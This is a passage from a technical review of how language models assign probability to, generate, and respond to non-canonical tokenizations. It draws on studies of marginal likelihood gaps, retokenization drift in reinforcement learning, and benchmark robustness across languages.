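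GPT-2 had the largest gap, 1.99%, on transcripts of White House speeches. BLOOM's gap on the speeches was only 0.23%, so the size of the gap depends on the model as well as the text. GPT-2 is several years older than the speeches, but its gap on equally recent news articles was 0.30%, so its age is probably not the main reason for the larger gap.

Geh and colleagues used much shorter strings from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They tested Gemma-2B, Llama 2 and Mamba-130M, a small model with a different architecture. As they drew more samples, their estimates of the marginal settled close to the canonical probability, and they found no string with a meaningfully higher marginal.

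*Where is the signal in [token,iza,tion] space?*, a poster by the same group (Geh, Zhang and colleagues), gives figures for the single word "Tokens". Under Llama 2, the canonical [Tok, ens] holds 99.6% of the word's probability, and the other 51 tokenizations share the remaining 0.4%.

### From a small gap to a tiny share

The percentages for whole texts are relative gaps in perplexity or log-likelihood, not shares of probability. The table converts several of the gaps that Chirkova and colleagues measured into canonical shares, a step they do not take. The conversion is based on an assumed four characters per token, so an 800-token passage has 3,200 characters.

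| Model and text | Gap per character (bits) | Relative gap | Gap over 3,200 characters | Canonical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, French | 0.0008 | 0.10% | 2.6 bits | 1 in 6 |
| BLOOM, speeches | 0.0020 | 0.23% | 6.4 bits | 1 in 84 |
| GPT-2, news | 0.0028 | 0.30% | 9.0 bits | 1 in 500 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.0050 | 0.45% | 16 bits | 1 in 65,000 |
| BLOOM, Urdu | 0.0088 | 1.00% | 28 bits | 1 in 300 million |
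| BLOOM, Basque | 0.0163 | 1.31% | 52 bits | 1 in 5 × 10^15 |
| GPT-2, speeches | 0.0204 | 1.99% | 65 bits | 1 in 4 × 10^19 |
| GPT-2, tweets | 0.0307 | 1.56% | 98 bits | 1 in 4 × 10^29 |

Even with the French gap, among the smallest measured, five sixths of the probability is on non-canonical sequences. This share depends on the gap in bits, not on the relative gap. GPT-2's relative gap was larger for speeches than for tweets only because speeches are more predictable, which makes the denominator of the relative gap smaller.

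Cao and Rimell's results convert in the same way. Their 1.9% improvement on preprint abstracts is 0.027 bits per word, so a 150-word abstract would have a gap of about 4 bits and a canonical share of 6%. For 150 words of news similar to the training data, the share would be 67%.

The calculated canonical share is much larger for short texts. At GPT-2's Wikipedia rate, a 30-character answer would have a canonical share of 90%. The gap would be 0.15 bits out of a total of around 33 bits, so it would hardly show in a comparison of log-probabilities. The near-equality that Geh and colleagues found for short answers is therefore compatible with a tiny canonical share for a long article.

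Converted to shares, the exact marginals that Chirkova and colleagues computed for short phrases show how much the wording matters:

| Phrase | Canonical share |
|---|---|
| It's Friday today | 99.99% |
| the Buffalo-Pitt road | 98.8% |
| Did organgatuangs fly | 70% |
| runspiration from quotes | 55% |

Even when the canonical sequence has a tiny share of a passage's probability, most of the rest is spread over a great many sequences that nearly match it. In the GPT-2 test on Wikipedia, only 0.9% of the word-sized blocks in the sampled tokenizations had a non-canonical split. A passage of 3,200 characters has about 580 words, based on the average word length in WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. A typical sampled tokenization would therefore split about five of those words non-canonically.

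### Rare words, code and odd spacing

Chirkova and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia blocks by the probability that their sampling procedure, using GPT-2's scores, assigned to the canonical split, so those few words are not a random selection.

| Probability of the canonical split | Share of blocks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.999 | 90% | Many, larger, amphibians |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 6.1% | crocodiles, sailed, precursors |
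| 0.9 to 0.99 | 2.2% | warships, Tomasz, redemption |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.7% | paedomorphic, ironclad, Urabi |
| Below 0.5 | 0.7% | temnospondyls, Pugong, semiaquatic |

They point out that rare words have fewer training examples and also need more tokens, while a common word is often a single token. GPT-2's results on tweets fit this account. Blocks that made up at least one in 10,000 of the total got a non-canonical split in 2.2% of draws, against 7.5% for rarer blocks. The common blocks were a single token 83% of the time, compared with 31% for the rarer ones.

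For some strings, a non-canonical encoding is more probable than the canonical one. Gemma's canonical encoding of "tongueless" is [tong, uel, ess]. Geh and colleagues found that it accounts for 0.474 of the word's probability, while [tongue, less] accounts for 0.518. For "Hypnopaturist", apparently an invented word, the canonical [Hyp, nop, atu, rist] accounts for 0.0004 and [Hyp, no, patu, rist] for 0.9948.

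Names in computer code can behave in the same way. For "HEADER_DELIMITER" with a space before it, Geh and colleagues report in their poster that the canonical sequence has a 0.010 share of the probability. A sequence that makes the space a separate token has 0.412, and one that splits "HEADER" into "HEAD" and "ER" has 0.330. The group found such cases by examining text that models had generated non-canonically, so these examples can't be used to estimate how often the canonical share falls this low.

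Unusual formatting can have the same effect on a passage of ordinary words. Vieira and colleagues, in their 2025 work on canonical encodings, give the example of a 170-character passage (approximate length) about the English actor Robert Boulter. It comes from WikiText, which puts spaces around punctuation and writes some hyphens as "@-@". Under GPT-2, the canonical encoding has 2.7% of the passage's probability and ranks only fourth among the encodings they listed. The other encodings split nearly all the words identically and differ mainly in how they group the newlines, the spaces and the "@-@" mark. The gap between the canonical encoding's log probability and the passage's total is about 0.03 bits per character, six times GPT-2's average on Wikipedia.

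### What an average over passages hides

A word with canonical share s adds −log2(s) bits to a passage's gap, so a few words can add more than all the others combined. In a Wikipedia passage of 580 words, about four would fall in the lowest group, with canonical probability below 0.5. Even if every other word had the lowest canonical probability its group allows, together they would add only about 7 bits. The average gap is 16 bits, so those four words would have to add the other 9. This calculation is rough because it treats the sampling probabilities as true shares.

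A single word as extreme as "Hypnopaturist" would add 11 bits to the gap. In a passage of 3,200 characters, that is 0.0035 bits per character, or about 70% of GPT-2's average gap on Wikipedia. Removing the word would make the canonical share more than 2,000 times as large.

The gap also varies between passages. GPT-2's share of 1 in 65,000 on Wikipedia comes from averaging the gap in bits, so a few passages with very large gaps can dominate it. If half the passages had a gap of 2 bits and the other half 30, the average would be 16 bits, even though half the passages would have a canonical share of 25%. Chirkova and colleagues plotted each passage's gap and found that the gaps clustered near zero for sources with a low average but were widely scattered for sources with a high one. The tweet results need particular care because each passage joins many separate tweets. A single tweet is much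 shorter, and its canonical share can be close to 100% if it contains only common words.

A model also tends to split a repeated word the same way it did before. Cao and Rimell measured the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, for repeated words in English news. It was 2.59 when a word had the same split as before and 16.69 when it had a new one. An article that mentions "temnospondyls" twenty times therefore involves closer to one uncertain choice than twenty. Multiplying the shares of individual words as if they were independent would exaggerate the total gap, although the measured gaps already reflect the repetition.

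The average also doesn't show whether the canonical sequence is the most probable one. One word like "tongueless" is enough to make another sequence more probable. Cao and Rimell found that keeping only the most probable of their sampled tokenizations gave most of the improvement they got from summing all of them. So on their preprint abstracts, much of the gain came from finding a more probable sequence than the canonical one, rather than from adding up many improbable ones.

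### Newer models

*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) later found much larger gaps. The method was to go through a text byte by byte, keep the most probable partial token sequences at each point, and add up their probabilities.

| Model | Canonical (bits per byte) | Marginal (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.76 | 0.64 |
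| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The relative gaps are between 16% and 20%, at least eight times the largest that Chirkova and colleagues reported. They are no smaller for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model than for the 1-billion-parameter one. According to the paper, the gaps arise because the models assign non-negligible probability to non-canonical sequences and because the most probable sequence for the text is often non-canonical. Very few sequences seem to matter. For Llama-3.2-1B, keeping 128 candidates instead of 2 changed the estimate by only about 0.0001 bits per byte.

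These figures are weak evidence about text in general because they come from only the first 4,000 bytes, or roughly 700 words, of a WikiText test file. The file has the same odd spacing as the Boulter passage, and this version also replaces rare words with a placeholder. Chirkova and colleagues used a raw version that keeps them. The newer study does not show which parts of the text produced the gap, so a few recurring formatting marks could account for much of it. Still, it shows that a modern model can have a gap far above 2% on some text.

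Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, studied short answers and translated sentences with Llama 2 and with Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Like Geh and colleagues, they found that the canonical sequence had most of the probability. Much of the rest was on sequences very close to it, such as those that differ only by splitting one canonical token in two.

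They used this pattern to check the older estimates. They listed all the sequences that differ by one such cut, added randomly chosen short sequences, and summed the probabilities. Because the sum counts no sequence twice, it cannot exceed the true non-canonical total. They then ran the look-ahead sampling method that Geh and colleagues had used, with the same number of samples. Depending on the model and task, the method's estimate was below their sum, and therefore certainly too low, in 52% to 83% of cases.

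A single run of the method will therefore underestimate a string's non-canonical probability more often than not. For the shortest strings, Geh and colleagues could check their estimates against exact marginals, so the near-equality they found there still holds. For longer strings they had only the estimates, and the true non-canonical share may be larger than estimated.

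## How often do models write non-canonical sequences?

A chat model that rephrases a short English text writes a non-canonical sequence less than 1% of the time. For translations into Turkish, the rate can exceed 40%, and a base model writing without a prompt fails the round-trip test in about 45% to 75% of its outputs. These rates count a whole output as non-canonical even if only one word in a long text is oddly split.

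### Base models without a prompt

Without a prompt, a base model (one trained to continue text but not further trained as an assistant) writes something like a random document from its training data, such as a news story, a web page in Thai or a file of source code. Geh and colleagues sampled from models this way and found that longer outputs were less likely to be canonical. The large majority of the non-canonical outputs were not English prose, and many were code or text in languages that use characters outside the basic Latin alphabet.

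Vieira and colleagues measured how much the predictions of GPT-2 and Llama 3 models improve when all non-canonical sequences are ruled out. We can use their results to calculate the canonicality rate Z, the probability that a sampled output is canonical. Ruling out non-canonical sequences divides the probability of every canonical one by Z, so that the total is 1 again. This lowers the loss on any text by −log2 Z bits. On newspaper text, GPT-2 small's average loss fell by 1.9 bits, from 201.0 to 199.1, so Z is 2^(−1.9), or 27%.

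| Model | Fall in loss (bits) | Derived Z | Non-canonical outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.9 | 27% | 73% |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.9 to 2.0 | 25% to 27% | 73% to 75% |
| GPT-2 large | 1.2 | 44% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.5 | 35% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.8 to 0.9 | 54% to 57% | 43% to 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 38% | 62% |

Vieira and colleagues give the losses to the nearest 0.1 bit, so rounding could make each derived Z about 7% too high or too low (GPT-2 small's could be from 25% to 29%). Z does not always increase with model size, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama has a lower Z than the 3-billion-parameter one.

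The GPT-2 figures apply to outputs cut off at 1,024 tokens, and Z was still falling at that length. For the Llama models, Z leveled off after about 256 tokens, which would happen if most of their outputs had ended by then. If every GPT-2 small output ran to the limit, a Z of 27% would correspond to a constant chance of about 1 in 800 per token that the output becomes non-canonical.

### Which mistakes they make

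Vieira and colleagues also listed the 20 non-canonical pairs of neighboring tokens that each model wrote most often. Many spell ordinary words or names that the tokenizer would have split differently or not at all. The GPT-2 models wrote [ normal, ized], [US, A] and [ ESP, N], and Llama-3.2-1B wrote [ UP, DATE]. They found no clear pattern in which words the models wrote non-canonically.

For all three Llama models, the most frequent pair consisted of unusual spaces, either non-breaking spaces or the full-width spaces found in Chinese and Japanese text. Some of these may be false alarms from the pair test, like those with GPT-2's double newline. In any case, this pair has little effect on Z, because even for Llama-3.1-8B, where it was most common, it appeared about once per 100 outputs.

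The mistakes are spread over a very large number of token pairs. GPT-2 small's 20 most frequent non-canonical pairs occur a combined 0.023 times per output, approximately, while 73% of its outputs contain at least one non-canonical pair. So at most about 3% of the non-canonical outputs contain any of those 20, and blocking all 20 would hardly change the share of outputs that are non-canonical.

### Chat models with a prompt

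Most users prompt models that have been further trained as assistants. Chatzi and colleagues gave such models Wikipedia texts of 30 to 300 characters to translate, spell-check or rephrase. They used 100 texts for each task and language and sampled 100 answers to each prompt at temperature 1.0. For spell-checking, they first added typos by replacing each lowercase Latin letter with 10% probability. They also had the models work step by step through MGSM, a set of 250 school math problems in several languages.

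The table gives the percentage of non-canonical outputs for two open models, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct second.

| Output language | Rephrasing | Spell checking | Translation | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2 / 0.7 | 5.5 / 8.6 | – | 4.2 / 0.7 |
| French | 2.2 / 3.7 | 11.8 / 18.4 | 3.5 / 8.6 | 13.0 / 0.6 |
| Portuguese | 2.2 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 16.8 | 3.9 / 10.0 | – |
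| German | 5.7 / 4.9 | 10.4 / 19.0 | 6.1 / 17.6 | 22.3 / 29.4 |
| Spanish | – | – | – | 14.1 / 5.2 |
| Swahili | 10.3 / 18.0 | 17.4 / 19.4 | 18.6 / 37.2 | 32.7 / 42.5 |
| Turkish | 17.0 / 17.0 | 26.8 / 33.4 | 27.6 / 44.4 | – |

Even on the same task, the rate varies widely by language. When rephrasing, Llama was 85 times as likely to write a non-canonical sequence in Turkish as in English. Turkish and Swahili both build long words out of many parts, and the training data probably contain far less of either language than of English.

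The rate also depends on the task. Llama's rate in English was 0.2% for rephrasing but 5.5% for spell checking. The typos are a likely cause, because the tokenizer breaks a misspelt word into unusual pieces, and the model may reuse some of them when it writes the word again. Qwen's results on the math problems are harder to explain. Its rate was 29.4% in German but only 0.6% in French, which is lower than its rate for rephrasing French, a much simpler task.

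These texts are short, and longer answers have more chances to become non-canonical. If the rephrased English texts averaged 50 tokens and the chance of becoming non-canonical were the same at every token, then for 1,000-token answers Llama's rate would rise from 0.2% to 4% and Qwen's from 0.7% to 13%. A 1,000-token Turkish translation by Qwen would almost certainly be non-canonical.

Chatzi and colleagues tested only languages in Latin script because, they explain, a token in most other scripts very often covers no more than one character, so many texts have only one possible tokenization. This is not true of every script and tokenizer. For example, one of the frequent mistakes Vieira and colleagues list for Llama-3.1-8B is a pair of Cyrillic tokens, the first of which has three letters. Geh and colleagues also found many of their non-canonical outputs in languages with non-Latin scripts,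 so the rates for Russian or Japanese could be substantial.

### Closed models

For closed models, Chatzi and colleagues could establish only lower bounds, based on token counts, on how often the models write non-canonical sequences. In the German tasks, the lower bound for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was under 1%.

At least 7% of the Turkish and Swahili prompts given to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini led to two or more identical texts with different token counts. Each of these prompts must have had at least one non-canonical output among its 100, so at least 0.07% of all outputs in these languages were non-canonical. The actual rate is probably well above that, since this test misses many non-canonical outputs.

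OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku also produced identical German texts with different token counts in at least one task. The longest tokenization of a text had up to 15% more tokens than the shortest, so a customer who pays by the token could pay up to 15% more for the same words.

### Repeated words keep their split

These differences in token count may not average out over a long text, because a model can keep splitting a word in the same non-canonical way. Chatzi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate 100 English Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 3,000 characters into German. They looked at words that the model first wrote non-canonically and then used again. In 88% of these cases, every later occurrence (they followed up to ten) had the same non-canonical split. In 10%, all the later occurrences were canonical, and in 2% they were mixed.

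For example, two translations of an article about a Russian naval rank both repeat the word "Stabsoffiziere" (staff officers). Throughout, one uses a non-canonical split and the other uses the canonical one.

Persistence means that the later words often have unusual splits themselves, probably because the model's own earlier tokens are part of its context and models tend to repeat what is there. Cao and Rimell's measurements on news articles also showed this tendency. Persistence is separate from the prefix property, which concerns only whether the whole sequence counts as canonical.

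Persistence makes the approximation Z ≈ (1 − e)^n less reliable, because the formula treats every token as an independent chance of a non-canonical split. Suppose a text uses a rare name ten times, and the model has a 5% chance of splitting it non-canonically. If the uses were independent, the text would stay canonical with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the first use determined all the others, that probability would be 95%, and each of the remaining texts would contain ten non-canonical names. The average would be half a non-canonical name per text in both cases.

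GPT-4o mini's behavior after a non-canonical first use is close to the second case. The estimates of 4% and 13% for long English answers are therefore probably too high for texts that repeat their vocabulary. But a long output that becomes non-canonical is likely to contain several unusual splits.

### Re-encoded text in reinforcement learning

Developers who train models by reinforcement learning have a practical reason to compare the sampled tokens with the canonical ones. The model writes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and an update makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. Software agents often call the model through an interface that returns only text, so the trainer has to encode that text again. If the model split a word non-canonically, the update then applies to tokens the model never wrote.

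The name for this problem, retokenization drift, comes from *No More Retokenization Drift* (2025), a post on the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. In its example, a model writes "HAVING" as [H, AVING], and the tokenizer turns the text back into tokens as [HAV, ING]. The post lists two other causes, reformatted tool calls and differences between the templates that lay out a conversation, but these can change the text itself.

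According to vLLM, different token splits of the same text show up constantly in practice. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), a guide to training agents, says that decoding tokens to text and re-encoding them usually returns the same tokens. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often it doesn't. They sampled 2,048 attempts from each of four models in three settings, then decoded and re-encoded them. The settings were adding three-digit numbers, GSM8K (a set of school math problems) with the models' usual chat format, and GSM8K without it. The table shows the percentage of attempts whose tokens changed.

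| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20 | 4.05 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Only the smallest model had a rate of non-canonical sequences above 0.4%. Re-encoding changed an average of 2.6 tokens per affected attempt, so it changed at most 0.08% of all tokens in any setting. Of the 274 stretches of text whose tokens changed, 201 had fewer tokens after re-encoding because the model had split something the tokenizer keeps together. Another 65 had the same number of tokens with a boundary in a different place, and only 8 had more tokens.

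Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the sampled token IDs. vLLM now has an option that returns them along with the text, and LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes a training system that stores them throughout each attempt. Operators also need the IDs to measure how often a model writes non-canonical sequences, because encoding logged text always gives the canonical sequence, whatever the model originally sampled.

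### How far re-encoding moves an update

To measure the effect on training, Dong and Qin computed two updates to the same copy of a model from the same eight attempts. One update used the tokens as sampled, and the other used a version with some tokens split in two. They divided the distance between the two updates by their average size, then did the same for two updates from different batches of attempts. R is the ratio of the two results. An R of 1 means that splitting tokens changes the update as much as using a different batch.

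On addition with Qwen2.5-0.5B, splitting one random token in each attempt, or about one token in 25, gave an R of 0.556. Splitting 3% of the tokens gave 0.475, and splitting a third gave 0.945. Splitting the earliest possible token in each attempt moved the update 1.65 times as far as splitting the latest. The changes to the update pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up over a training run instead of canceling out.

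Reweighting the update cannot correct this in general, as Dong and Qin prove for a simple model that stores its probabilities in tables. For example, a model might choose among the strings aa, ab, ba and bb and receive a reward for writing ab. If each string is a single token, the update lowers the scores of the other three in proportion to their probabilities, which changes the ratio between the probabilities of ba and bb unless they were equally likely. If each letter is its own token, that ratio depends only on the table for what follows b, which an update on ab does not change. When ba and bb differ in probability, the two updated models can assign the same probabilities to the strings only if the update is zero.

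These experiments show how sensitive an update is, but they changed far more tokens than re-encoding normally does. The mildest test split 3% of tokens, nearly 40 times the highest share that re-encoding changed in the count of real attempts. The tests also split tokens, whereas real re-encoding mostly merges them. Dong and Qin could not test merging at a similar rate because the models' outputs contained too few pairs to merge.

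Dong and Qin also ran full training on GSM8K with a tenth of the tokens split. Training on the sampled tokens gave higher final accuracy in 14 of 18 pairs of runs, with an average advantage of 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). Their preregistered analysis excluded two pairs in which the model trained on sampled tokens did very badly, and gave an advantage of 2.9 points (interval 1.0 to 4.6). Because the split tokens did better in both excluded pairs, Dong and Qin give more weight to the result for all 18. Since the effect of changing a tenth of the tokens is this uncertain, changing fewer than one in a thousand probably makes little difference to final accuracy.

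### Why the figures differ

The rates for Llama-3.1-8B alone range from 62% for the base version without a prompt to 0.05% for the chat version on GSM8K. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in what the two versions write. The unprompted base model produces code, rare languages and odd formatting, while the chat model, asked for a short solution in English, keeps to common words.

Sampling settings also affect the rate. Chatzi and colleagues measured a rate of 4.2% for the chat version of this model on English math problems, at least 17 times the rates Dong and Qin found on GSM8K, the source of MGSM's problems. Both used a temperature of 1.0, but at each step Dong and Qin kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, which removes many unlikely non-canonical continuations. They also asked for brief reasoning and stopped each answer at 200 tokens,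 so sampling may not explain the whole difference.

Lowering the temperature should have a similar effect. Suppose a non-canonical token has a probability of 0.1% and the canonical one has the other 99.9%. At a temperature of 0.7, the non-canonical token's probability falls to about 0.005%, or one in 19,000. But lower temperatures make the non-canonical split more likely for words like "tongueless", where Gemma already gives it more probability than the canonical one.

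Training also affects the rate of non-canonical output. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-1.7B have the same vocabulary, but their rates on GSM8K in chat format were 5.18% and 0.15%. The models differ in both size and training, so either could explain the gap. *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can make non-canonical output far more common, so the rates of ordinary models are not an upper bound.

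The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3, so the figures do not cover the frontier models released in 2026. They also provide little evidence about long hidden reasoning, which Chatzi and colleagues left out of their counts. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers has many more chances to split text in a non-canonical way, and any such split in the reasoning stays in its context when it writes the answer.

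## Does a model behave differently when the same text is split differently?

Yes, although the difference is often small in English. When experimenters re-split a whole prompt at random, chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters keep 73% to 93% of their average benchmark score. Losses are larger in many other languages. Nearly all of these tests split the prompt far more heavily than a model splits its own output, and the few that used the models' own splits are harder to interpret.

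### Random splits in English

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks covering school science, math, common sense, trivia and reading. They changed each prompt's tokens but not its wording. In the character-level version, every character is its own token. The random version replaces each canonical token with a token sequence that spells it, chosen with equal probability from all such sequences, including the token itself. This can add boundaries but never removes one, so GPT-2's [T, hing] could become [T, h, ing] but not [Th, ing].

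The table shows how much of its canonical score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Random splits | Character level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that did better on canonical prompts also lost less accuracy under random splits. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four answer options, random splits lowered Qwen's accuracy from 94.4% to 92.2% and OLMo's from 85.4% to 48.4%. Retention figures, which give the share of its canonical score that a model keeps, understate the losses because guessing also earns points. A model that guessed every answer would score about 25%, which is 29% of OLMo's canonical score.

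Finer splits generally lowered scores more. The models also kept more of their score when they wrote out an answer than when they picked a multiple-choice letter. They wrote these answers in ordinary tokens even after a character-level prompt, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that this normally split text helped the models as they continued writing.

### Splits that help

Models do better on some tasks with a non-canonical split. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes [100, 000, 0]. Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, so that digits with the same place value line up. This almost doubled accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers. Splitting prompts into single characters helped with three other tasks.

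| Task for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit arithmetic | 36.5% | 70.2% |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Finding words for an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |

The results show that the split can decide whether an answer is right. They do not show how often another split would help in ordinary use, because the researchers picked tasks in which letters or digits matter. Someone who logged only the text would see the same sum solved in one run and failed in another, with nothing in the log to explain the difference.

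### Base models and chat models

Base models do much worse. Given a request for a recipe split into single characters, one began its answer "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues scored spelling as the share of words found among the 10,000 most common in English, and no base model scored above 0.317.

Two further tests on Llama-3.1-8B suggest why. The first asked the model to repeat a word that the prompt spelled out one character at a time, correcting any typos. The base version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the chat version 92.0%, so both could read the word. The second asked which of two words was misspelled, when one had a real typo and the other only an unusual split. The base version scored 48.2% and the chat version 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both versions apparently treat an unusual split like a typo. A base model continues a text in the style it finds, including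 typos, while a chat model has learned to answer fluently however the user writes.

Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned a small base model on example instructions and responses, and it became robust too. This depended on a marker between the instruction and the response. The model still wrote well with a plain "Question" and "Answer", but its spelling score fell from 0.786 to 0.070 when they ran the instruction and response together. Markers alone were not enough, since the score was 0.181 when they cut ordinary responses in two and labeled the halves as instruction and response.

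### Rebuilding words from letters

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the internal states of chat models reading prompts split into single characters. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. They compared the hidden states of single characters with the model's stored representations of whole tokens, and counted a canonical token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position.

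The models recovered between 51% and 97% of the canonical tokens at their best layer. To test whether the models use these recovered words, Yang and colleagues subtracted them from the hidden states. Accuracy dropped substantially when the subtraction began in the early layers, but hardly at all when it began in the late ones. The models therefore seem to reassemble the words and then work with them much as usual.

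The recovery score does not explain why some models handle character-level prompts better than others. These prompts lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores by only 2 to 9 percentage points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 31 to 36 points, yet Llama recovered more of the tokens on all four benchmarks.

### When in training the robustness appears

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2-7B through its training. They call re-splitting a prompt "retokenization", and perfect symmetry would mean that the split makes no difference. They re-split each canonical token of the task with a fixed probability, using the same random method as Zheng and colleagues. They tried five probabilities from 20% to 100% and made 30 versions of each prompt at each setting, plus the canonical one. The model always output its most probable next token, so any variation in its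 answers came from the split. They calculated how often at least one of k versions led to a correct answer.

Jain and colleagues compared checkpoints from pretraining with checkpoints from three later stages: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference training, and reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the failure rate with re-split prompts fell early in pretraining and fell steeply again at supervised fine-tuning. Preference training reduced it further, and reinforcement learning reduced it only marginally. They conclude that post-training is the main reason models become insensitive to how text is split.

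Success with canonical prompts jumped at the same stage, which weakens this evidence. A model that gets better at following instructions and writing programs will pass more tests however the text is split. Jain and colleagues themselves note that robustness tracked overall competence rather than emerging as a separate skill.

Another of their experiments suggests that models learn to read unusual splits during pretraining. They showed OLMo-2-7B a passage with random splits, followed by the same passage in canonical form. Its average loss on the second copy fell from about 2.5 nats per token without the first copy to 0.06 with it (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the model recognized almost all of the text. This ability grew steadily over pretraining. Together with the base-model results, this suggests that post-training teaches a model to respond normally to splits it already understands.

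Models are still not completely indifferent to how text is split. Over pretraining, the hidden states for different splits of a prompt moved closer together in most layers but never became identical. Models could solve some programming problems only with a re-split prompt. The effect also varied by model family. Qwen3-8B did almost as well with re-split prompts as with canonical ones, while Gemma and Pythia models showed much larger gaps.

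### Other languages

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* extends the test to 27 languages, using six benchmarks and three chat models. It draws random splits from all possible tokenizations of the prompt, so they can move token boundaries as well as add them. The table gives the average drop relative to the canonical score.

| Model | Random splits | Character level |
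|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's loss with random splits is almost twice the 12.3% that Zheng and colleagues measured in English, although the benchmarks and sampling methods differ. Qwen's accuracy stayed close to its canonical level in English, French, Russian and Portuguese even with very fine splits, but fell further in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. On average the models lost more on written answers than on multiple choice, the reverse of the English result, so writing out an answer does not reliably reduce the loss.

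The study links these differences to fragmentation, the number of tokens the tokenizer normally uses per word. Models tended to be more sensitive to the split in more fragmented languages, except where the canonical split is already close to one character per token and little remains to change. For example, a typical Gujarati sentence has only about 13 possible tokenizations with Qwen's vocabulary, compared with roughly 10^60 with Gemma's. Random splits lowered Qwen's accuracy on Gujarati science questions from 54.3% to 52.6%, and Gemma's from 60.8% to 56.6%.

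Random splits also make prompts longer, which could itself hurt performance. To check this, the study repeated the science questions using only splits with at most 5% more tokens than the canonical sequence. The published results do not name the model, but the average of the canonical scores exactly matches Qwen3-8B's.

| Language | Canonical | Up to 5% more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0% | 87.9% |
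| French | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Chinese | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| German | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% |
| Basque | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| Nepali | 57.6% | 50.8% |
| Hungarian | 78.9% | 71.1% |

When the splits stayed close to the canonical length, the average loss over all 24 languages in this test was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for unrestricted random splits. In English, almost no loss remained. Length alone therefore cannot explain the gap, as the study concludes, but the study's statement that the gap largely persists is too strong, because more than half of the average loss disappeared.

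Larger models were somewhat more robust. On a multilingual reading test, the relative loss fell from 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 10.8% for the 14-billion one.

### Training on random splits

Developers can reduce this sensitivity by training on several splits of the same text. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. The version trained only on canonical sequences lost 29.8% of its accuracy on random splits. Versions trained on random splits kept nearly constant accuracy however finely the questions were split, and did just as well on canonical prompts.

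The multilingual study had less success with a similar method. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, with up to 30 splits of each. Accuracy on random splits rose from 71.8% to 74.8% across languages, but canonical accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8%. The relative loss from random splitting was 8.5% before training and 8.6% in the best-scoring version after training, so the model got better at the questions but no less sensitive to the split. Steger and colleagues used about nine times as many training examples and tested on the same kind of task and in the same language as they trained on, which may explain the difference.

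### Information in improbable sequences

The experiments so far changed the prompt, but Geh and colleagues changed how they scored a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. The usual method picks the answer whose canonical sequence is most probable. They computed a second score for each answer from its non-canonical sequences alone, rescaled each set of scores to add up to 1, and took a weighted average of each answer's two scores.

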